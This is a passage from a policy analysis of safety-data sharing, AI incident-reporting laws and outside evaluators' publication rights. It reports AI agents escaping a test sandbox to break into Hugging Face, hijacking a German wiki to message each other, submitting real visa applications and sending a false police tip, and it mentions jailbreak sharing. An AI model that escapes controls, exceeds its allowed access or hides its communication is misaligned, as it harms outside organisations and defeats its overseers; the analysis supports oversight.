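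Other organisations knew less. The Army didn't belong to ASIAS, and none of its pilots had filed a near-miss report about the area. The airline did belong, but it couldn't see the automated distance data. Most helicopter operators didn't know that their aircraft were setting off collision alarms in airliners. One operator changed its procedures once it learned that its own helicopters were involved, but the FAA had no established process for telling operators.

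The NTSB concluded that limited access to the data and limited use of it both made the danger harder to identify. Wider sharing would have helped the Army and the airline more than the FAA, which already had the evidence but failed to recognise the pattern.

### Peer pressure among nuclear plants

The plant owners who founded INPO after Three Mile Island had reason to worry about each other's plants, because another serious accident could have turned the public against them all. Federal law also makes every reactor owner contribute if the damage from an accident exceeds the operator's own insurance. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about the industry *Hostages of Each Other*.

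About every two years, INPO sends a team that includes staff from other companies to inspect a plant and rate it from 1, the best, to 5. The public doesn't see the rating, but INPO has traditionally announced ratings to the industry's chief executives at a closed annual meeting, where those with poor ratings have to face their peers. The owners' mutual insurer considers the ratings when it sets premiums, so a poor one costs the owner money. INPO also circulates reports of equipment failures and operating mistakes among plants. The nuclear regulator, the NRC, can read INPO's evaluations but can't freely publish them, a restriction like the one at issue in *Critical Mass*.

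The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows the limits of private pressure. INPO had repeatedly criticised the plant but hadn't got the changes it wanted. In 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner a scathing assessment of its management, and the company's two top executives left in 1988. INPO's criticism seems to have had more effect after the regulator publicly shut the plant down.

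INPO still inspects American nuclear plants, and after Chernobyl, operators around the world formed a similar association. But INPO's methods may not suit every industry. In 1979, most of its members were local monopolies that didn't compete for customers, so one utility could help another without losing business. Robotaxi companies compete with each other for many of the same customers, and so do AI developers. Companies in these industries also don't have to pay for their competitors' accidents, although a serious accident could lead to stricter rules for the whole industry.

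### What carmakers put into PARTS

PARTS, which NHTSA and several carmakers began in 2018, deals with less sensitive information. Carmakers tell MITRE which of their vehicles have features such as automatic emergency braking, and MITRE matches those vehicles with police crash reports. The published results combine the manufacturers' data. In 2022, PARTS reported that automatic emergency braking, together with a collision warning, had cut rear-end crashes by 49 percent. In 2025, a larger study of about 98 million vehicles found that the reduction had grown from 46 percent for 2015–2017 models to 52 percent for 2021–2023 models. Automatic braking for pedestrians cut frontal crashes with people outside vehicles by only 9 percent.

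No single carmaker could have measured this so precisely from its own vehicles. But PARTS has succeeded partly because it asks companies to share little. A list of which cars have automatic braking doesn't reveal how the braking works, whereas the labelled near-crash data described in the Cornell interviews could give away years of expensive work. Combining the manufacturers' data also hides which of them has the best automatic braking. A public ranking would help car buyers and the carmakers whose systems perform badly, but those carmakers might leave PARTS if it published one.

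### The agreement among AI developers

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit backed by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, its members signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement that covers three kinds of information, according to the forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The first is weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The second is threats to members' systems, such as hackers. The third is evidence that a model has a dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

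The agreement lets recipients use the information only for safety or security purposes, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists. For example, a company that receives a jailbreak can use it to test and strengthen its own safeguards or to create training examples that correct a known weakness. These limits partly address the worry that rivals will use safety information to copy a product, though a company might struggle to prove that a rival had broken them.

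By February 2026, members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, security vulnerabilities and improved safety procedures, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. In May, the Forum reported "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but did not say what they were. These claims are plausible, since a jailbreak that works on one model often works on others, but they all come from the organisation that runs the scheme.

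The Forum's membership is also narrow. It does not include SpaceXAI or any start-ups, as Just Security notes. If a jailbreak no longer works on members' models, an attacker can try it on a model whose developer never received the warning. The Army's absence from ASIAS left a similar gap. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier developers, and later perhaps with governments. Like the contributor-only pool in the six-firm model, the Forum keeps outsiders from benefiting without contributing. But because sharing is voluntary, a member may be able to take more than it gives.

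The companies have also used the Forum to protect their products. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three developers were sharing information there about attempts to copy their models by collecting the models' answers. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), Meserole, who directs the Forum, gave Congress a safety reason for this, arguing that such copying transfers a model's abilities but not its safeguards. That is a real danger, but the companies would want to stop the copying even if it were harmless, because it helps competitors take their customers.

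### What competition law allows

American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn price-fixing outright but judge most other cooperation between competitors under the "rule of reason", by weighing its benefits against its harm to competition. Telling a rival about a jailbreak is probably legal under this rule because both companies can fix their models and continue to compete. The legal risk is greater if they also discuss prices, customers or launch dates. An intermediary such as MITRE reduces the risk because member companies see only combined results.

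Companies' main complaint is that they can't predict how officials will apply antitrust law. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have withdrawn their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors, along with health-care policy statements that had described some information-sharing as legally safe. In early 2026, the agencies asked the public what new guidance should cover, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). A company can ask either agency for an opinion on a specific plan, but the answer often takes months, as Just Security observes. The AI developers were unsure what the law let them exchange even while they were sharing information about model copying, according to the International Center for Law & Economics.

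Lawfare suggests that Congress could protect safety cooperation by law, perhaps by copying the antitrust exemption for sharing cybersecurity information. Officials could also publish new guidance without waiting for Congress. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks companies already have more room for joint safety work than one would think from the argument over an exemption. The record of older schemes supports him, as airlines have pooled data through ASIAS since 2007.

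By late 2026, the public argument was mostly about whether AI companies could agree to slow down. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a lawsuit accusing the four companies of having done so illegally. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the Federal Trade Commission's chair questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety rules and antitrust exemptions. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether a coordinated slowdown for safety would need special protection.

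An agreement to delay products limits what customers can buy, so it raises much harder questions than a warning about a security flaw. Congress could protect such warnings without allowing agreements to delay products. Keeping the two apart would also help the Forum, because officials who distrust a slowdown may otherwise become suspicious of every meeting between its members.

### Whether secrecy brings in more reports

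Some of the best evidence comes from Denmark. Until 2001, Danish air traffic controllers who reported a mistake risked punishment, and journalists could obtain their reports. Parliament then made the reports confidential and protected the people who filed them. Controllers filed 15 reports in the year before the change and more than 900 in the year after, according to Peter Nørbjerg of Naviair, the country's air traffic control company. The new law also made reporting compulsory, so although the changes together increased reporting, we can't tell how much confidentiality contributed.

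The evidence from ASRS has the same problem. The program has received over 1.5 million reports, according to the flight-training site Boldmethod, but pilots who file one also get protection from penalties. Many might still report if NASA published their names and the FAA kept waiving penalties, though they would have to worry about employers and lawyers.

Confidentiality also can't overcome every reason to stay silent. In research cited by the NTSB, pilots said they didn't report because it took effort, they feared the consequences, or they doubted anything would change. Confidentiality helps only with the fear. Controllers at Reagan National told investigators they were comfortable using their confidential reporting programme, and they filed about 40 reports a year. But the FAA's failure to act on their proposals gave them reason to doubt that reporting was worthwhile. Elsewhere in the air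 traffic organisation, some employees feared retaliation, and one safety specialist would talk to investigators only after she had retired. The Washington Examiner reported that an NTSB investigator told the board that managers "often discouraged filing reports because it made the facility look bad".

All of this evidence is about individuals, such as pilots who might lose a licence for reporting a mistake. A company that reports a fault might face a fine, a lawsuit or lower sales. The Frontier Model Forum argues that companies will share less if they fear these consequences, and it does not want participation in a sharing scheme to automatically trigger a duty to report to a regulator. Meserole also asked Congress to clarify when the public could obtain information that companies volunteer to agencies. The Transportation Research Board's *Models for Data Sharing and Governance for Automated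 Vehicles and Shared Mobility* (2020) points out in a review of vehicle data that open-records laws differ between states, which adds to the uncertainty.

The argument is reasonable for jailbreaks and near-misses, which a company may be able to keep to itself. It is weaker for the serious incidents that some AI laws already require companies to report. Sharing such an incident with rivals first shouldn't relieve a company of that duty. Nobody has measured how much less AI developers would tell one another if more of what they share became public.

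### Whether pooling prevents accidents

The fatal accident rate for commercial aviation in the United States fell by 83 percent in the decade before 2007. ASIAS includes this fall in its history, but can't have caused it, because the programme was only just starting when the industry reported the improvement. A joint government and industry team that studied past accidents may have contributed. McCollum writes in *Pioneering Partnership Celebrates 15 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety*, an article published by MITRE, that ASIAS has "transformed aviation safety". MITRE runs the pool, so its praise is not independent evidence.

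The 2013 audit found that only five of the 76 safety measures the joint team had identified since 2007 came from the confidential ASIAS data. Aviation Week's *What ASIAS Has Wrought* later counted 19. Neither count shows how many accidents the measures prevented. A change at Denver's airport is easier to connect to the data. ASIAS helped to analyse the risk of collisions between planes approaching parallel runways, and in 2022, after a decade of work, the airport adopted an approach path that keeps them further apart.

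The 2009 crash of a Colgan Air flight suggests that a company may be less safe if it doesn't learn from others. The plane stalled near Buffalo, New York, and 50 people died. Colgan had no fully working programme for analysing its flight data. The US National Transportation Safety Board thought the airline might have benefited from other airlines' information about the same type of aircraft, but couldn't know whether that information would have prevented the crash.

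The evidence from other industries has similar limits. Emergency shutdowns at American reactors became far less common after INPO's founding, but the NRC also tightened its rules, and owners had a strong financial reason to avoid shutdowns. PARTS measured how much automatic braking reduces crashes, not how much PARTS itself reduces them. Better evidence would be a carmaker improving its brakes because of the results. Pooling has helped people find hazards they would probably have missed alone, but nobody has shown how many lives it has saved.

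### How outsiders can check a secret pool

The main objection to these schemes is that the public can't tell whether a hazard appears in the shared data, or whether anyone is dealing with it. Passengers flying into Washington had no practical way of knowing how often helicopters came close to their planes. When the regulator itself is at fault, as the FAA was, secrecy also protects it from criticism. Even during the investigation, the FAA repeatedly failed to provide information the NTSB had requested.

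Secrecy can also keep information from officials who could use it. In 2013, most FAA inspectors could not see the confidential ASIAS data, because airlines had supplied it on the understanding that the FAA would not use it to police them. Among the inspectors and analysts surveyed who knew of ASIAS, 74 percent thought access to national trends would improve their oversight. An inspector whose airline flew a particular type of aircraft wanted to know what had gone wrong on that type at other airlines. They weren't asking for those airlines' names. The FAA agreed to provide national trends, but inspectors still didn't have them in 2021.

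The industry replies that people will stop reporting if their accounts become public. The Danish figures make this a serious concern, but it applies mainly to accounts that people choose to give. Radar records a close encounter whether or not the pilot reports it. The NTSB has therefore recommended that the FAA define a close encounter objectively and publish a database of where they happen. Such a database would have shown the public the danger near Reagan National without exposing any pilot's confidential report. A standard search for near-crashes could supply a similar database for self-driving cars.

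An independent auditor can check a pool of voluntary reports on the public's behalf. Congress ordered the 2013 audit of ASIAS, which showed how many safety measures the confidential data had produced and who couldn't see the data, without revealing what any airline had submitted. The Frontier Model Forum's updates don't include comparable figures. The Forum could publish how many warnings its members exchange, how many led to a fix and how long the fixes took. These figures wouldn't help an attacker or reveal a company's design, and they would let outsiders judge whether the agreement is improving safety.

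## What frontier AI developers must publish, report or may withhold

Members of the Frontier Model Forum choose what to tell one another, but laws in California, New York and the European Union require frontier developers to publish some safety knowledge and report some to officials in confidence. The laws also specify what companies may withhold. Legislators finished all three texts before the summer of 2026, when it emerged that AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers. It is doubtful whether the laws cover those break-ins.

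### What California makes public

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to companies that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply to large developers, meaning those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. For example, the model might help somebody make a biological weapon or evade its developer's control. The framework must also explain how the company protects its model weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how a model behaves. If the company materially changes the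 framework, it must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days.

SB 53 also requires every frontier developer to publish a short report when it releases a new model, with basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The law has no rule on what those evaluators may publish themselves. Because it requires only summaries, a company can disclose that a model has a dangerous ability without publishing the test that revealed it.

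A developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years.

These grounds are narrower than FOIA's Exemption 4, which also covers confidential commercial information that isn't a trade secret. A company would struggle to call an embarrassing test result a trade secret if rivals could gain nothing from it. But developers don't need approval before redacting, and SB 53 doesn't set out a way for the public to challenge a redaction. When EPA checked chemical companies' confidentiality claims, many failed, so some of AI developers' redactions will probably be unjustified too. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which apply only to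 large developers and can't exceed $1 million per violation, less than 0.2 percent of such a company's annual revenue.

### What only California's officials receive

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. They can cover models that the developer has not publicly disclosed.

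All frontier developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The standard report contains only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and a note of whether it involved internal use of a model. Developers don't have to explain the cause or say what they have fixed.

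Both kinds of document are exempt from the California Public Records Act. The legislature reasoned that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to protect a description of an unrepaired weakness, but the exemption covers the entire report, including the date. NHTSA's crash forms show that a government can protect particular fields and publish the rest.

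The office may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government. From 2027, it must also give the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. Anonymising this information will be difficult because there are so few frontier developers. If the office receives two reports in a year, it may be unable to describe either failure mode without revealing whose model failed. Yet SB 53 gives competitors no other way to learn from a reported incident.

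Members of the public, as well as companies, can report incidents to officials. Employees who manage these risks may go to the Attorney General or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe the company is creating a specific and substantial danger, and the company may not punish them for it.

### New York's additions

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies most of SB 53, including its size thresholds, its grounds for redaction and its definition of a critical safety incident. As under SB 53, incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, even after officials pass them to another agency.

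The main difference for companies is that they must report faster, within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that it has. Large developers must also file a statement identifying their major owners, and a repeat violation can cost them up to $3 million.

New York also gave its officials more freedom to change the rules. The Department of Financial Services office that runs the scheme may consider further reporting or publication requirements, including requirements for information after a critical safety incident. It could use that power to make companies publish a factual account of each incident while it keeps their original reports confidential.

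### Fuller reports in Brussels

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Companies can follow a voluntary Code of Practice as one way to show that they comply. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* (European Commission) asks for much more than California does.

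A company that follows the Code gives the AI Office its safety framework and a report on each model. It must also keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, safety tests and safeguards for at least ten years after release, and be ready to supply them. European regulators can therefore learn about a model's design, which SB 53 does not require companies to disclose.

Companies have two days to file an initial incident report on a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. The initial report covers the victims, the chain of events and the company's response. A final report, due within 60 days of the incident's resolution, adds a root-cause analysis that includes the inputs and outputs involved and the safeguards that failed. An engineer could often use this analysis to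 build a test for another company's model.

The public gets less information than officials do. Companies must publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They may remove details that would weaken their safeguards, as well as "sensitive commercial information", which could include much more than trade secrets. The Code's publication rule doesn't require them to explain what they removed. The Code also doesn't require companies to publish incident reports, and Article 78 of the Act requires officials to protect confidential information they receive.

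| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Framework and a report on each new model | The same, plus a list of large developers | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where necessary to manage risk |
| Sent to officials | Incident reports and summaries of internal-use risks | The same, plus a statement of ownership | Framework, model reports and incident reports, with design details on request |
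| Grounds for removing material from publications | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | The same | Sensitive commercial information, effectiveness of safeguards |
| Must the company explain removals? | Yes, as far as secrecy allows | Yes, as far as secrecy allows | The Code's publication rule doesn't require it |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
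| Can the public request incident reports? | No, they are exempt | No, they are exempt | Confidentiality rules apply |
| What competitors learn from incident reports | Possibly something from an annual anonymised report | The same, from 2028 | No routine sharing of lessons |

The European approach depends on officials having the time and skill to use what they receive. The independent experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. If the unit is too small, detailed reports could go unread, and outside researchers can't review them instead because they don't have access.

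### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in a closed environment with limited internet access. According to OpenAI's account, quoted by DW, the models used a substantial amount of computing power to find a way onto the open internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to look for help with the test. Hugging Face reported the intrusion first, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*.

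California officials said the break-in fell below the state's reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI. This is unsurprising given how the state's law, SB 53, defines a critical safety incident. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if someone dies or is hurt. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the break-in caused nothing on that scale. SB 53's property-damage threshold is $1 billion, while NHTSA's main one for driverless cars is $1,000.

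The only part of the definition that doesn't require harm covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to provoke such deception doesn't count. OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking, so that exception might not apply. But a regulator would still have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI, rather than finding a hole in its defences, and that the episode demonstrated the increased risk, while a company would have an obvious interest in deciding that it didn't.

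New York's faster deadline wouldn't have helped, because its definition is the same. Fischer and Presta (2026) say in *AI Goes Off Script* that by the end of November no breakout had clearly met the definition in California, New York or Illinois, which has passed a similar law.

### What OpenAI told the EU

OpenAI reported the break-in to the AI Office, although lawyers disagree about whether it had to. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. The definition doesn't list hacking. The Commission has said that cybersecurity breaches can qualify, but Fischer and Presta note that this guidance isn't binding.

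Another dispute is whether the Act covers an incident that happened during testing. The think tank cep argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the Act excludes testing before a model goes on the market, and that OpenAI was testing an unreleased model. However, one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, is a released product available in Europe, according to the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face*. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, conclude that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The duty to report may therefore depend on whether a released model took part, which makes no difference to the organisation that the agents broke into.

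The AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August, and it sent developers its first formal information requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, says the office found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient. The office asked both companies about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. The questions to Anthropic followed an incident in which one of its models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

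OpenAI seems to have been selective about what it reported. Independent security researchers said publicly in September that its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. The Commission told Euractiv that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on the episode (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, 2026). OpenAI said that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws. If OpenAI was right, it may have had nothing to report, but outsiders can't check that without its logs.

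Accounts conflict over whether OpenAI reported another incident, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to send each other messages. Euractiv wrote that OpenAI hadn't reported it, but The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says a Commission spokesperson confirmed the filing and wouldn't give its date. The date matters because the takeover happened in the spring, and the law requires a report without undue delay. Publishing just the date of each report would settle such questions without revealing anything about a model.

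### How the public found out

Most of what the public knows about these incidents came from sources other than the reporting laws. Hugging Face announced an intrusion into its systems. OpenAI then published a technical report and let METR, an outside evaluator, investigate. Anthropic published a report on break-ins by its own models. These documents contain far more detail than SB 53 would have made public even if the incidents had met its threshold.

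Companies can therefore be open without a legal duty. But OpenAI had less choice than usual in this case, since its victim had already gone public. OpenAI was slower to report that one of its agents had breached the Australian Medicare statistics portal. Fischer and Presta report that it waited a month after discovering the breach before telling the government, which it did by emailing a general public inbox. It later apologised, saying it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. When Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, Google took nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only after a newspaper asked for comment.

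Voluntary accounts are also hard to check. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance points out that almost everything known about the Hugging Face break-in came from the company responsible. The Alliance seems to have written this before METR's report, but METR also depended on OpenAI for access.

### Twenty visa applications

Some incidents might become public only if the developer chooses to disclose them. In October 2026, Anthropic revealed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live website and submitted it there. This happened in May and August. The department didn't process any of the applications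 and said its systems were never compromised.

The applications injured nobody and did no obvious damage, so SB 53 almost certainly didn't require a report. Anthropic told the government anyway and published an account of this and other unintended actions. The account shows how much a developer can share without revealing its design. Another company could learn from it that an agent may switch to a real website when a practice one breaks, and could test for this by breaking its own practice sites.

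Voluntary reporting is weak because the company decides when to report and which incidents to include. Another of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police, who heard about it in early October, criticised the delay. Most of the delay came before Anthropic knew what had happened, so only better monitoring would have shortened it much. A reporting deadline that starts when the company discovers an incident would have had little effect.

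### The federal position

The White House responded to the visa disclosure within days. Its new Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a reporting process. The legal basis for this requirement is unclear. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that no federal law generally requires AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour before it has done concrete harm. Other laws apply in particular cases. Publicly listed companies have four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident once they decide it matters to investors, and every state requires companies to notify people about some leaks of personal data.

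Also in October, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and two security agencies published voluntary guidance that would cover many of the cases state law misses. According to Hoefer, the guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not they affect outsiders. A control near-miss is an event that creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. The Hugging Face break-in and the visa applications both appear to be control incidents. The agencies also ask companies to preserve evidence, analyse root causes and strengthen their controls before restarting a system, and the guidance provides channels for telling all three agencies what happened.

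California could give federal guidance like this more force. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as the state's. A developer that chooses to follow the federal standard violates state law if it falls short. The federal standard doesn't have to require developers to send any reports to California. New York has a similar provision but requires a copy of each report.

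Congress is considering its own rules. Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would give companies seven days to tell the Commerce Department about certain dangerous incidents, including attempts by models to evade human oversight, according to PYMNTS. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a broader House bill introduced in July, takes much of its definition of catastrophic risk from the state laws.

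The government has been less open about how it tests models before release. In June 2026, an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give officials access to leading models up to 30 days before launch, according to Lawfare. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Security may be a reason to withhold test results, but withholding the rules is harder to justify, because without them the public can't tell what the tests cover or whether officials treat companies alike.

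### What GovAI and Carnegie would change

GovAI wants mandatory reporting to cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. That would remove most of the doubt about the Hugging Face case. GovAI also recommends independent investigations of the most serious events, rules requiring developers to preserve certain data, and more reliable ways to trace an agent to its operator. These proposals reinforce each other, since investigators can't reconstruct what an agent did if the developer has deleted the logs, and victims can't report an agent if they can't identify it.

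GovAI's last recommendation would help competitors the most. Developers would have to plan how to fix a failure, officials would check that they had fixed it, and other companies would receive the lessons. At present, a developer could send the EU an excellent root-cause analysis while a rival keeps running agents with the same fault.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) is more supportive of the existing approach. It describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government the means to check their claims. It recommends that California get enough information about serious incidents, build up the organisations that test and assess models, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. Some contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or California's Office of Emergency Services, so the report reflects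 experience close to the law rather than an outside view.

Carnegie also warns that early rules can lock in bad policy because AI changes so fast, while waiting leaves people exposed. The risk of locking in bad policy is a better argument against telling companies exactly how to build safe models than against making them report failures, because the reports would help legislators decide what to require.

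### Objections to wider disclosure

Companies' most serious objection is that candid reporting creates evidence against them. A useful incident report records what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would value the same details. SB 53's exemption from public-records requests only partly addresses this, because the law doesn't stop a plaintiff from seeking the report in a lawsuit. The EU Code states that reporting isn't an admission of wrongdoing, but a report can still be damaging evidence.

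GovAI proposes testing safe harbours, which protect companies from some legal consequences if they report early and candidly. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* makes a similar suggestion. The FAA's limited waiver for pilots who report to NASA is a sensible model. An AI developer could likewise be protected from fines if it promptly reports a near miss, while remaining liable for any damage its agents caused.

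Companies may also worry that early reports will be wrong. OpenAI gave a similar reason in Australia, saying it had wanted to finish its internal investigation first. The rules already address most of this problem, because California and New York let companies amend their reports and the EU Code separates the initial report from the root-cause analysis.

Near misses are harder to handle. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes them in its working definition of an incident but finds no agreed definition for AI. If every attempt by an agent to open a blocked page counted as a near miss, a company running thousands of agents could send a regulator more reports than it could review. The companies with the best monitoring would report the most and might look the least safe, as happens with driver-assistance crashes. The federal guidance reduces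 the volume by requiring a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. Requiring every developer to keep the same logs would make the numbers easier to compare.

Publishing the details of an escape could also help someone repeat it. That is a strong reason to keep the method secret until companies have fixed the weakness, but a much weaker reason not to tell the organisation whose systems the agents entered. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires developers to notify that organisation. Such a duty would have entitled the Australian government and the Philadelphia police to a prompt warning, without requiring OpenAI or Anthropic to publish anything about their models.

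## Who decides what outside evaluators of AI models may publish

California's SB 53 leaves what outside evaluators may publish to private contracts. An evaluator usually can't test an unreleased model without the developer's permission, so the developer can set conditions. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting evaluators' staff work inside their offices, an arrangement known as embedded evaluation. Embedded staff see much more than earlier testers did, so the companies have more reason to worry about what the staff write.

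### What a contract can forbid

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's agreements with evaluators. Under one, an evaluator could publish research on its findings only for non-commercial purposes, without disclosing confidential information, and with OpenAI's written approval. Confidential information included OpenAI's technology and research, the evaluator's work for the company, and the terms of the contract.

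It also included all outputs of unreleased models, even those from early versions of a model that was later released. If an evaluator found dangerous behaviour in an early version and OpenAI changed the model before launch, the evaluator still needed permission to describe that behaviour.

Another, looser excerpt ended confidentiality after two years for everything except trade secrets, and let researchers publish non-commercial work on the publicly available version. OpenAI said that it reviewed drafts for confidentiality and accuracy, and that no payment depended on the results. But the excerpts didn't require OpenAI to explain a refusal, and they gave the evaluator nobody else to appeal to.

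### Promises in September, negotiations in October

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier company to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access (quoted in Gyges, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). The team would check safety practices and report incidents. He said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later (Reuters, *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026). In its principles, OpenAI also asked for time to fix problems before evaluators published them (Constantin, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, 2026).

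In private, both companies wanted more control. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that the companies feared that published findings would reveal trade secrets and that embedded staff would take what they learned to a rival. The safeguards under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. As of 5 October, both companies still wanted strict control over publication, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

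Anthropic replied that evaluators it already knew chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to approve reports from new firms while those firms learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove secret details, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts. Accounts differ on what the contracts seen by Reuters allow. Stan writes that one contract allows evaluators to publish confidential details without the company's consent, while Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) says that some contracts forbid this. The second account fits OpenAI's 2025 excerpts better.

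The fear of leaks is reasonable, because someone who has watched two rivals train their models knows things that each would pay to learn, and can pass them on without copying a file. But such a leak would happen in conversation, so it is a reason to vet and restrict people, not to edit their public reports. Supervision also has a drawback, because an engineer may not criticise the company's safety work to an evaluator while a colleague is listening. A ban on working at two labs would be less disruptive if it applied only to individuals. METR, the non-profit evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, now works with both companies, and few other organisations could replace it.

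### What the evaluators got

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic can still require METR to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

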